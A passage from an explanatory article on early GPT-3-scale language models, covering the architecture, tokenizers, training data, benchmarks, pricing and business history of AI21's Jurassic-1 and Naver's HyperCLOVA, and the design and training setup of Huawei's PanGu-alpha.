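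For a simplified transformer with L layers and width w, they proved that R grows in two different ways. Leaving out constants and smaller terms,

$$\log_3 R \sim 3^L \ \text{ if } L < \log_3 w, \qquad \log_3 R \sim L \times w \ \text{ if } L > \log_3 w.$$

Adding layers therefore helps much more than adding width, up to a threshold that depends on the width. Beyond it, depth and width contribute about equally. For GPT-3's width the threshold is between eight and nine layers, and GPT-3 has 96, far beyond it. That alone doesn't make 96 layers too many, because extra depth does no harm in the theory.

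The penalty came from experiments. Levine and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters, and looked for the width at which a deeper network began to beat a shallower one of the same size. Below that width the deeper network often did worse, which the theory had not predicted. The crossover width grew exponentially with depth:

$$\ln w = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L.$$

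Putting this width into 12 × L × w² gives the model size that suits each depth, which is about 165 billion parameters for 80 layers and about 1.17 trillion for 96. By this estimate, GPT-3 had about 16 layers too many.

AI21 chose 76 layers instead of 80 to suit the hardware. The layers had to divide into pipeline stages with equal work, the heads had to divide evenly among the GPUs, and the size of each head had to be a multiple of eight. The right model size grows exponentially with depth, so the same formula gives only about 100 billion parameters for 76 layers. Jumbo is therefore slightly too shallow by the theory it follows.

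The prediction extrapolates to models about 300 times larger than any in the experiments. Levine and colleagues expected an error of 20% or less in the predicted size at 100 layers, but that estimate covers only the uncertainty in the fitted numbers and assumes the same curve still holds at that scale. Lieber and colleagues don't report a 96-layer model trained on the same text, so their results don't show whether the new shape improved Jumbo's predictions.

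AI21 compared Jurassic-1's speed with that of GPT-3's architecture on the same hardware. Training steps were 1.5% faster, processing text in batches was 7% faster, and generating text was up to 23% faster. Jurassic-1 has fewer, wider layers, which helps because a GPU can do the work within a layer in parallel but has to finish one layer before starting the next. This matters most in generation, where the model produces one token at a time and much of the chip would otherwise sit idle.

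### A vocabulary with whole phrases

GPT-3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes (an English letter takes one byte), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Developers normally forbid merges across spaces, so no English token is longer than a word.

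That rule limits how much text the average token can cover, however large the vocabulary. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, calculated that even if every word in their test text had its own token, the average token would cover only 4.68 bytes. GPT-3's tokenizer already averages about 4.4 bytes per token on AI21's English samples.

AI21 dropped the rule and trained a tokenizer with 256,000 entries, including "New York Yankees" and "run of the mill". In VentureBeat's example, "Once in a while I like to visit New York City" takes 11 tokens for GPT-3 and four for Jurassic-1. On average across five kinds of English text, Lieber and colleagues measured 0.163 tokens per byte, against 0.227 for GPT-3. Since 0.163 / 0.227 ≈ 0.72, Jurassic-1 needs 28% fewer tokens for the same text. It also means that the same number of training tokens covers more text:

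$$\frac{300 \times 10^9}{0.163} \approx 1.8 \text{ TB}, \qquad \frac{300 \times 10^9}{0.227} \approx 1.3 \text{ TB}.$$

So although both models had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, Jumbo had about 10 bytes of text per parameter and GPT-3 about 7.5, assuming the training text resembled the English samples. The saving was smaller on scientific papers and computer code, about 21%.

Users could also fit more worked examples in a prompt, since 2,048 tokens hold about 12,600 bytes of English in Jurassic-1 and 9,000 in GPT-3. AI21 estimated that the shorter token sequences made queries up to 1.4 times faster, or nearly 1.8 times with the new layer shape. The second figure must rely on the best case, the 23% gain in text generation. However, AI21 had to store the larger embedding table, about 2% of Jumbo's parameters, and compute probabilities for five times as many tokens at each step.

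Commenters in *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum discussion from the time of the release, disagreed about whether longer tokens would help. One hoped that the tokenizer would make it easier to add large numbers. Another replied that GPT-3 had trouble with sums, rhymes and acronyms because tokens hide individual characters, so longer ones might make these problems worse.

AI21 didn't test this, but Liu and colleagues later did. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and training compute, and allowed only one to have tokens longer than a word. That model averaged 43.8% over 30 tasks, against 39.8% for the other, and took 27% less compute to run. It did better on arithmetic (59.3% against 54.8%) but worse on LAMBADA, the last-word test (70.6% against 77.0%).

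This is good evidence for tokens that span words, but weaker evidence for AI21's tokenizer. Liu and colleagues built 180,000 ordinary tokens before allowing phrases. When they allowed merges across spaces from the start, the program often joined the end of one word to the beginning of the next. In 2025 they still described tokens confined to single words as almost universal, although vocabularies had grown to 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 250,000 for Google's Gemma. Building phrase vocabularies was also slow. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) reports that an earlier method took 4.7 CPU-days on one gigabyte of text, and presents a much faster one.

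### AI21's comparison with GPT-3

Lieber and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted text from 19 collections, including web pages, legal documents, books and code. They divided the log-probability of each document by its length in bytes so that the models' different vocabularies would not distort the comparison. Jumbo averaged −0.488 per byte and GPT-3 −0.564, where closer to zero is better. Jumbo scored better on 16 collections and worse on three: a set of books, a set of philosophy papers and YouTube subtitles.

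Jumbo's win is less clear than it looks, because J1-Large also beat GPT-3 on average, with −0.535, despite being less than a twentieth of its size. Yet J1-Large was well behind GPT-3 on the question-answering tasks that AI21 ran next. The most likely explanation is that AI21's training text was more like the test text. StackExchange and film subtitles, for instance, were among both AI21's training sources and the 19 test collections. Jumbo's largest leads were on emails, number problems and code, where the choice of training data could easily matter more than the model's design.

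The second test consisted of ten zero-shot tasks from the GPT-3 paper:

| Task | Questions | GPT-3 | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 1,172 | 50.2% | 48.1% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 2,376 | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,270 | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 10,042 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 80.1% | 81.4% |
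| RACE-high (high-school reading) | 3,498 | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| RACE-middle (middle-school reading) | 1,436 | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 277 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 1,871 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1,267 | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 66.7% |

GPT-3 won five tasks, Jumbo won three, and they tied on two. The equal averages depend on RTE, the smallest test, where Jumbo led by about 15 questions. Without RTE, GPT-3 is ahead by about 0.7 points. That gap means little, since Jumbo's score on ARC-Challenge varied from 47.5% to 49.7% when Lieber and colleagues changed only the labels and line breaks in the prompt. It is fair to conclude from this table that Jumbo is about as good as GPT-3, but the 19 text collections don't justify calling it better.

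AI21 ran all these tests itself, although it published the code. OpenAI's API offered models named Curie and Davinci without giving their sizes, so AI21 inferred from their scores that they were the versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Lieber and colleagues acknowledged that the API models might differ slightly from those in OpenAI's paper.

In its few-shot tests, AI21 compared J1-Large with Curie on two text classification tasks. J1-Large's accuracy kept rising as AI21 added more examples than would fit in a GPT-3 prompt. This supports the case for the tokenizer, at least on tasks with many categories. AI21 reported no few-shot results for the 178-billion-parameter Jumbo, so it didn't show that the advantage carries over to the larger model.

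Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told VentureBeat that he saw nothing fundamentally new in Jumbo but considered it an impressive feat of engineering, and he had "little doubt" that it would match GPT-3. Abhishek Iyer, the founder of a text-mining company, was less impressed by its general knowledge. He reported in VentureBeat in September 2021 that Jumbo scored 55.4% on 157 trivia questions and GPT-3 scored 73%, though only GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

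### AI21 Studio

AI21 sold access to Jurassic-1 through AI21 Studio, a website and API. The company's launch post, *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, called Jumbo the largest language model "ever released for general use by developers". A commenter in *New GPT-3 competitor* thought public access mattered far more than the tokenizer or the layer shape. Other organisations had already announced models as large as GPT-3, but hardly anyone outside those organisations could use them. AI21 Studio gave developers who disliked OpenAI's restrictions an alternative.

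The open beta required a phone number and gave each user 10,000 free tokens a day with Jumbo. Iyer found this too little to run benchmarks, and AI21 had not yet announced prices. OpenAI dropped its waiting list that November, so AI21's advantage in access lasted about three months.

Customers could also train custom versions of Jurassic-1 with as few as 50 to 100 examples. AI21 told VentureBeat that it would review each request by hand to prevent abuse and would limit how much text users could generate in the beta. It declined to say what it had done about bias before the release. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington with early access, got the model to produce antisemitic statements using AI21's preset scenarios and called it "fragile". AI21 said Jurassic-1 was "marginally less biased" than GPT-3 on StereoSet, a test for stereotypes.

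By March 2023, Jumbo had the highest output price of the 12 commercial models compared in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper's price table is labelled in dollars per 10 million tokens, but the GPT-4 prices in its text imply that the figures are per million. On that reading, Jumbo charged $250 per million tokens of output, more than four times GPT-4's price, plus half a cent per request and nothing for the prompt. GPT-3 cost $20 per million tokens for both prompts and answers.

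This pricing suited tasks with long prompts and short answers, such as classifying text with many examples in the prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 10-token answer, a request cost about 2 cents with GPT-3 and 0.7 cents with Jumbo. With a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, GPT-3 cost 1.2 cents and Jumbo about 9.5 cents, even allowing for Jumbo needing fewer tokens for the same text. AI21's smaller models were much cheaper. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an independent comparison of 30 models, spent $10,926 on Jumbo and $1,128 on J1-Large for roughly the same number of queries.

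AI21 Labs (2023) named three customers in a press release. The games company Latitude used Jurassic-1 to produce game worlds, Harambee built a chatbot for its youth employment programmes, and Verb made a writing tool for authors. AI21 Labs also claimed "thousands of live applications" but gave no usage or revenue figures.

### After Jurassic-1

The same press release announced Jurassic-2 in March 2023. AI21 had added six European languages and trained its models to follow instructions, a feature OpenAI already offered when Iyer compared the two services in 2021. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier. According to *AI21 Labs on track at last?*, an interview with Shoham and Goshen in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, ChatGPT and its rivals offered for free what AI21 had been selling. Shoham said the company had decided after Jurassic not to build its own chatbot because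 the work would have been endless and expensive.

In March 2024, AI21 moved on to Jamba, a family of models with a different architecture and openly available weights. By August 2025, Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs* was calling the Jurassic models outdated. AI21 was also finding it harder to raise money by then. It had completed its last funding round in November 2023, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The press reported a $300 million round in 2025, but it never closed, according to *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

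In May 2026, AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped selling models, which it said were "not a sufficient source of income on their own", according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cited industry estimates that AI21's annual revenue had been below $50 million for several years, compared with recent annualized revenue of about $400 million at Mistral and $200 million at Cohere, which also sell language models to businesses. Calcalist also reported that Nebius, a cloud-computing company, was paying tens of millions of dollars to take over much of the engineering team. AI21 called the deal a commercial partnership and denied that it had sold the company. Shashua left within a couple of months, by which time AI21 had raised a total of about $336 million, according to Calcalist's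 *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.

AI21 had raised $34.5 million by August 2021, which was enough to match GPT-3 on most of the company's own tests. Continuing to develop new models over the following years took roughly ten times as much, and sales never covered the cost. In the November 2026 interview with Globes, Shoham said selling models was "just not good business", but he thought building them had given the company skills it still used. AI21 now takes open models, some from Nvidia, and trains them further on its customers' data.

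## HyperCLOVA, the first Korean model at GPT-3's scale

Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, while 92.7% was English, according to Naver's paper *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* While AI21 had to compete with OpenAI in English, Naver was working in a language that OpenAI had barely trained on, and it owned the services where Koreans had been writing for years. On 25 May 2021, three days short of a year after the GPT-3 paper, Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean model with 204 billion parameters. The largest model in the research paper that followed in September had 82 billion.

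### Naver's supercomputer

Naver announced the project on 8 October 2020, four months after OpenAI opened its API. Jin-gyu Lee reported in *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness* that the company was building a machine of more than 700 petaflops and wanted Korean and Japanese models that would surpass GPT-3. The computer began operating the same month. In November, Naver and the messaging company LINE announced that they would develop the Japanese model together (LINE, 2021). Naver's search engine began using HyperCLOVA to correct typos and suggest keywords on 6 May 2021, almost three weeks before Naver publicly announced the model.

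The 700 petaflops is more than twice the peak speed of the cluster that Naver used to train HyperCLOVA. The cluster had 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, in 128 servers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraFLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use in training, so the cluster's peak was about 320 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but ordinary training doesn't benefit from it. Naver probably used the doubled rating, at which 700 petaflops would take about 1,120 GPUs.

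### 204 billion parameters or 82 billion?

When Naver announced HyperCLOVA, it said the model had 204 billion parameters but did not give the number of layers or training tokens, or any test results. VentureBeat reported that Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, called the model notable but wanted more technical details before judging whether it was comparable to GPT-3.

The September paper gave such details for eight models, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. The largest has 64 layers and a width of 10,240, so its layers hold about 80.5 billion parameters by the usual formula, 12 × layers × width². Naver's internal tool, HyperCLOVA Studio, offered the 82-billion-parameter model and one with 39 billion.

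There is little evidence for the larger model. In November 2021, LINE engineer Toshinori Sato's *All We Need Is Prompting on a Pre-trained Japanese Large Language Model* (2021) included a slide marked "Work in progress" that listed a 204-billion-parameter model with the note "in 2022". The slide covered Japanese and multilingual models, so a Korean one could already have existed. A year later, *The Future of Coexistence with AI That Hyperscale AI Opens Up* (2022), a Korean slide deck by Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver's AI Lab, still dated "HyperCLOVA (204B)" to 2021. The press kept repeating the number, and in 2023 KED Global's *Naver eyes global market with new LLM HyperCLOVA X* attributed it to the successor model.

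Naver had the hardware to train a model with 204 billion parameters. At the speed it reported for the 82-billion-parameter model, training the larger one on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 67 days, and by May 2021 the supercomputer had been running for seven months. The claim is therefore plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from Naver and its partner. The announced model was GPT-3-scale by parameters, but the documented one was smaller than GPT-3 in both parameters and training compute.

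### A corpus from Naver's own services

Naver collected 561.8 billion tokens of text:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 billion | 49% |
| Cafe (online communities) | 83.3 billion | 15% |
| News | 73.8 billion | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 billion | 7% |
| KiN (questions and answers) | 27.3 billion | 5% |
| Modu (collections from the National Institute of Korean Language) | 6.0 billion | 1% |
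| English and Japanese Wikipedia | 5.2 billion | 1% |
| Other | 51.5 billion | 9% |

About 97% of HyperCLOVA's training data was Korean, 2% English and 0.5% Japanese. Korean Wikipedia, which anyone can download, made up only 0.04%, or about 200 million tokens. More than two thirds was written by ordinary users on Naver's blog, Cafe and KiN services. A competitor without such services would have struggled to assemble a similar dataset.

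Naver advertised that HyperCLOVA had "studied 6,500 times more Korean language data than GPT-3", which is about right. HyperCLOVA's corpus had 545 billion Korean tokens, so the multiple implies about 84 million for GPT-3, or 0.017% of OpenAI's 499-billion-token corpus, although the two companies split text into tokens differently. Naver now makes the same claim about GPT-4 on the product page for HyperCLOVA's successor, but OpenAI has never published what GPT-4's training data contained.

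Like OpenAI, Naver filtered out low-quality documents with a classifier and removed duplicates. It also discarded spam and text with too much swearing. Product reviews were often repetitive because of a rule about their length. From KiN, Naver kept only answers that the asker had accepted or that came from certified experts such as doctors and lawyers. It dropped even accepted answers if the writer had a poor reputation score.

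Naver also masked phone numbers, bank accounts and the numbers on identity documents, but kept the parts that can't identify anyone, such as the age and gender encoded in a resident registration number. Its researchers cited the recent legal trouble over private data left in the training text of Luda, a Korean startup's chatbot.

### Splitting Korean into tokens

GPT-3's tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging bytes. An English letter takes one byte, but a Korean syllable, written as a single block such as 한 (*han*), takes three. The tokenizer therefore needs merges just to represent one syllable as a single token. If its training text contains too little Korean to produce those merges, a syllable can take three tokens. At that rate, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds fewer than 700 syllables.

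Training the tokenizer on Korean text solves only part of this. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verb stems, so 학교 (*hakgyo*, "school") becomes 학교에 ("to school") or 학교에서 ("at school"). Byte-pair encoding merges whatever often occurs together, regardless of grammar. It may make each of these forms a separate token, and the model then has to learn separately that each one refers to a school.

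Naver's "morpheme-aware" method adds grammar before the merging starts:

1. A program splits each sentence at its spaces.
2. A morpheme analyzer, which Naver had developed itself, splits the pieces again into morphemes, the smallest units that carry meaning. 학교에서 becomes 학교 and 에서.
3. Byte-pair encoding runs on the resulting pieces. It can merge bytes into syllables and syllables into longer tokens, but it can't merge across a boundary between pieces.
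4. New text goes through the same splits and then the learned merges. A rare character that has no token of its own stays as bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any text.

AI21 removed the boundaries between words to get longer tokens, whereas Naver added boundaries inside words to get more meaningful ones.

To test the method, Naver trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with three different tokenizers. One used plain byte-level merging. Another started from whole characters and could not represent characters missing from its vocabulary.

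| Task | Morpheme-aware | Byte-level | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| KorQuAD, exact answers (%) | 55.28 | 51.26 | 45.41 |
| YNAT, headline topics (F1) | 58.67 | 48.32 | 23.94 |
| KLUE-STS, sentence similarity (F1) | 60.89 | 60.45 | 59.83 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 20.03 | 19.95 | 16.73 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 3.83 | 4.61 | 3.62 |

KorQuAD tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, and YNAT tests how well it sorts news headlines into seven topics. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The character-level model did badly on headlines partly because it had no token for 젝, a syllable in the Korean word for "project".

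The morpheme-aware tokenizer gained four points on KorQuAD and ten on headlines, but did worse than plain byte-level merging when translating into English. The choice of prompt examples doesn't explain that loss, since changing them moved the score by only about 0.1. The researchers blamed the morpheme analyzer but didn't explain how it hurt translation. All three models translated into English too poorly to be useful. Naver considered it too expensive to repeat the comparison with larger models, so it is unknown whether the gains hold at 82 billion parameters.

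### Few-shot results

Naver compared its models after 150 billion training tokens each, because some had not finished training. For film reviews, each prompt contained 70 labelled examples, and the score is an average over 12 random sets of examples. For KorQuAD, the prompt contained a passage, four answered questions about it and a fifth to answer. The baselines are smaller models that other researchers had trained on each task, using 150,000 labelled examples for the film reviews.

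| Task | 137 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 39 billion | 82 billion | Trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMC, film reviews (% correct) | 73.1 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| KorQuAD (F1) | 23.9 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| YNAT (F1) | 29.0 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| KLUE-STS (F1) | 59.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 2.8 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
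| Korean to English (BLEU) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 40.3 |

The largest model came within two points of the baselines on film reviews and KorQuAD. It was about ten points behind on headlines and sentence similarity, and it scored barely a quarter of the baseline in translation into English. Naver's researchers suspected that the low translation score was due to the small amount of English in the corpus. The model scored three times as high translating into Korean, which supports their explanation.

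The HyperCLOVA paper says that performance rises steadily with size, which isn't quite true. On KLUE-STS, the models with 137 million and 13 billion parameters did about equally well, and one with 760 million did worse than both. Above 13 billion parameters, the film-review score hardly changed.

In its paper, Naver claims state-of-the-art few-shot performance in Korean, but it compares HyperCLOVA only with models trained for the task and didn't run GPT-3 on any of the tests. HyperCLOVA was probably better than GPT-3 in Korean because it was trained on so much more Korean text, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

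### Training the prompt instead of the model

With p-tuning, a developer adds extra lists of numbers, which don't correspond to any word, to the lists that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. Training on labelled examples adjusts these extra lists and the small network that produces them, but not the model's own parameters.

On the film reviews, p-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 87.9% to 91.7% and the 39-billion-parameter one from 88.0% to 93.0%. RoBERTa, a smaller language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same 150,000 reviews, reached 91.1%. With only 4,000 reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model still reached 90.7%. Naver reported no p-tuning result for its largest model, but training a prompt clearly helped more on this task than using a model six times larger, which had added only 0.3 points without p-tuning.

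Naver also tried p-tuning on a problem from its smart speakers. For example, if a user asks for a song by the singer IU and then says "How old?", the model has to rewrite the question as "How old is IU?". Without examples in the prompt, p-tuning improved the 39-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 47.7 to 73.8. Adding three examples to the trained prompt lowered the score to 71.2.

Customers who can only send and receive text can't use p-tuning, because it requires gradients from inside the model. Naver said it would offer those gradients through HyperCLOVA Studio.

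### The compute behind the 82-billion-parameter model

Training on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days on the 1,024 A100s. By the 6ND rule, that is

$$6 \times (82 \times 10^9) \times (150 \times 10^9) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Since 13.4 days are about 1.16 million seconds, each GPU averaged

$$\frac{7.4 \times 10^{22}}{1{,}024 \times (1.16 \times 10^6)} \approx 62\ \text{teraFLOP/s},$$

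which is 20% of its peak. Narayanan and colleagues' measurements for a model of GPT-3's size on the same number of A100s come to about 34% on the same basis. Naver didn't explain its lower speed. Its 13.4 days may include interruptions, which a short speed test leaves out.

The version in HyperCLOVA Studio was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. That doubles the compute to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half of GPT-3's, and gives 3.7 tokens per parameter. Neither model was trained on its full corpus. The corpora held 560 billion tokens for HyperCLOVA and 499 billion for GPT-3, which are the figures that press reports compared.

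### "AI sovereignty"

Naver presented HyperCLOVA as a matter of national independence. Its announcement promised Korea "AI sovereignty" against models that work mostly in English or Chinese. In Kang's *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty*, Ha argued for long-term research. According to the article, Naver reasoned that a company that does not research essential AI technology itself will end up depending on global companies for its services. In his 2022 slides, Ha compared this dependence to the fees that app stores charge.

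This was also a sound business argument for a company whose search engine competes with Google. Clark saw a wider trend of countries "asserting their own AI capacity", since a model reflects the culture in its training data. Sceptics in the same VentureBeat article considered such models prestige projects that advanced research very little. Naver owned the data and the trained model, but its independence was limited because the design came from OpenAI, and the chips and much of the training code came from Nvidia.

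### Products

Unlike AI21, Naver had large services of its own where it could use the model. By September 2021, HyperCLOVA was helping transcribe speech in the note-taking app Clova Note and picking out the most informative sentence from product reviews. In March 2022, Naver said its CLOVA MD service wrote more than 90% of the slogans for seasonal promotions on its shopping site.

In one of the paper's tests, a designer spent less than ten minutes preparing a prompt with five examples, and HyperCLOVA then wrote titles for sales events. Nine experts compared these with titles from mT5, a 580-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 examples. They preferred HyperCLOVA's titles in 46% of comparisons and mT5's in 35%, and the rest were ties. HyperCLOVA won 33% of its comparisons with titles by human professionals and lost 31%.

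HyperCLOVA was less impressive as a source of training data. The 39-billion-parameter model generated 125 example sentences for each of 20 types of customer request, such as asking about a reservation. A classifier trained on these sentences recognised 78.0% of real requests correctly. Training on real sentences instead gave 76.5% with four per request type and 83.0% with five.

The best-known product was CareCall, which first phoned people in Covid-19 quarantine to ask about symptoms. In November 2021, it began calling older people who lived alone in a district of Busan, and later spread to other cities. Seungjin Lee's *Giving Medicine and Shopping Together... 'HyperCLOVA' Penetrating Daily Life* described a 75-year-old woman who looked forward to the call every Wednesday. Ha put satisfaction above 90%, though that is the developer's own figure. Naver also sold access to outsiders through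 CLOVA Studio, and by late 2022 a government programme was paying for universities and startups to use it.

Naver's approach evidently worked in Japanese too. In Japan, LINE built its own corpus of about 500 billion tokens and said it used no private messages. With two examples in the prompt, its 39-billion-parameter model answered 85.0% of questions correctly on a Japanese reading test, compared with 86.7% for a BERT model that LINE had trained for comparison.

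### Naver's models in 2025 and 2026

HyperCLOVA X replaced HyperCLOVA in August 2023. In February 2025, Naver updated its flagship to a version with 40% fewer parameters and said this cut running costs by more than half (Naver, 2025). That December, it released two smaller models openly as its entry in a government competition to develop a Korean foundation model.

The government eliminated Naver in January 2026 because its entry did not meet the competition's requirement for original technology. According to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*, Naver had passed the benchmark tests but acknowledged using a vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers, from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The rules allowed open-source components but required teams to reset the weights and train them from scratch (The Korea Times, *Naver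 Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

Naver did win another state project in September 2026, for a cybersecurity model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Naver would contribute 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, about four times as many chips as it had used for HyperCLOVA. Naver is also still making its general models larger. In June, Hyun Dae-in's Korean newspaper report *Naver's next-generation AI model* (2026) put the next HyperCLOVA X at 500 billion parameters. In October, a company representative told Lee Na-yeon, in *What next for 'independent AI'?* (2026), that Naver was still working to increase the parameter count.

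## PanGu-alpha and the dense Chinese models

In late April 2021, a month before Naver announced HyperCLOVA, Huawei and its partners described a dense Chinese model with 207 billion parameters. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) usually rounds this to 200 billion, and also covers two smaller models with 2.6 billion and 13 billion. The team trained all three on Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, without Nvidia's chips or code. They wanted a Chinese model because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mainly on English and offered only limited access to it.

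The PanGu-alpha team came from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen. PCNL led the team, according to its project page, *PanGu-α Introduction*, although the press treated PanGu-alpha as a Huawei model.

### The query layer

The largest PanGu-alpha model has 64 layers and a width of 16,384. By the usual formula, 12 × layers × width², its layers hold about 206 billion parameters. Jurassic-1 is shallower and wider than GPT-3, and PanGu-alpha is much more so. By the formula of Levine and colleagues, a model of this size should have about 82 layers, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain why they chose 64.

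PanGu-alpha makes one change to GPT-3's architecture, at the top of the network. In an ordinary attention layer, the model computes a "query" from the list of numbers at each position and a "key" from the list at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more its position contributes to the result. The query at position *n* therefore comes from the token at position *n*, although the model's task is to predict the next token.

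PanGu-alpha has a final "query layer" that replaces this query with p_n, a learned list of numbers that stands for the next position. The match between query and keys is then

$$a_h = p_n W_h^q \left(W_h^k\right)^{\top} H_L^{\top},$$

where H_L is the output of the layer below, the two W matrices produce the query and the keys, and *h* numbers the attention heads. This query depends only on which position comes next, and the content of the text enters through H_L. Zeng and colleagues showed that a model with this layer could grow to 200 billion parameters. They did not compare it with a model without the layer, so its benefit is unknown.

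### From 80 TB of raw text to 1.1 TB

Huawei and its partners had no blogs or online communities like Naver's to draw on. They collected nearly 80 TB of raw text, mostly web pages from Common Crawl, and kept 1.1 TB:

| Source | Size | Tokens, as printed | Share of training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (2018 to 2020) | 714.9 GB | 176.2 billion | 62.8% | 0.85 |
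| E-books | 299 GB | 30.9 billion | 12.2% | 0.41 |
| News (1992 to 2011) | 35.5 GB | 19.8 billion | 7.8% | 2.2 |
| Public datasets | 27.9 GB | 25.8 billion | 10.2% | 3.65 |
| Encyclopedias | 22 GB | 5.8 billion | 6.9% | 3 |

The team first removed web pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese text, along with pages of advertising. It also dropped any page that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words. A classifier trained on 10,000 hand-picked junk documents then removed spam, and another scored the quality of each page. Unlike OpenAI, the team discarded every page that scored below a threshold.

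The standard program for removing near-duplicates took more than eight hours on less than 200 MB of text, so the team wrote a distributed version that handled 500 GB in three and a half hours.

To choose the filtering rules, the team trained a small model with 350 million parameters on 30 GB of filtered text and measured its perplexity on a separate set of good documents. The team kept a new rule if it lowered the perplexity. People also read samples after each round.

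### MindSpore and the Ascend processors

Zeng and colleagues list five kinds of parallelism in MindSpore, Huawei's training software, but the methods were not new. Data and pipeline parallelism have the same names in Nvidia's tools. "Op-level model parallelism" is tensor parallelism, "optimizer model parallelism" is ZeRO's division of the optimizer's data, and "rematerialization" is recomputing activations.

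To split a model across chips in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's programmers wrote parallel versions of the transformer's layers by hand and put all-reduces where the mathematics required them. With MindSpore, a developer writes the model as if for a single chip and adds a short note to each operation saying how many slices to cut along each dimension. The software then works out what the chips have to exchange.

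Suppose four chips have to multiply an input X by a weight matrix W:

- The note ((2, 1), (1, 2)) cuts X into two sets of rows and W into two sets of columns. Each chip gets a different pair and can compute its part of the result alone.
- The note ((2, 2), (2, 1)) also cuts the dimension along which the multiplication adds up its products. Each chip then has only a partial sum, so MindSpore inserts an all-reduce.

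If one operation's output is divided in a way the next can't use, MindSpore also finds an efficient series of exchanges to rearrange it. A team that wants to change the architecture therefore doesn't have to write a new parallel version of each unusual layer.

MindSpore automated the communication between devices when PanGu-alpha was trained, but Zeng and colleagues decided themselves how to split the work across those devices. They left an algorithm for finding the best split to future work. PCNL's description of MindSpore as the first framework in the industry with "fully automatic parallelism" therefore overstates what it did for PanGu-alpha.

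The PanGu-alpha team's plan for dividing the model among processors closely resembles the one Narayanan and colleagues recommended for Nvidia's chips the same month. The team split each layer eight ways inside a server and divided the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers each across the servers in a rack. Each copy of the model used 128 processors (8 × 16), so the full 2,048 held 16 copies.

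The team also divided the optimizer's data among the 16 copies of the model to save memory. An Ascend 910 had roughly 30 to 40 GB. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 207 billion parameters need about 3.3 TB, or 26 GB on each of the 128 processors, which leaves little room for activations. Dividing the optimizer's data reduces this to about 8 GB.

Zeng and colleagues do not report how fast the processors ran during training or how long the run took. Their work shows that a team could train a model of this size without Nvidia, but not how efficiently. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, considered the use of Huawei's processors and software notable and classed it as "chiplomacy", his word for the politics of chips.

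### The benchmarks stop at 13 billion parameters

VentureBeat suggested that PanGu-alpha might be the Chinese equivalent of GPT-3. Clark wrote that it was equivalent to GPT-3 in parameters and did "extraordinarily well" on Chinese benchmarks, though the benchmark results come only from the two smaller PanGu-alpha models.

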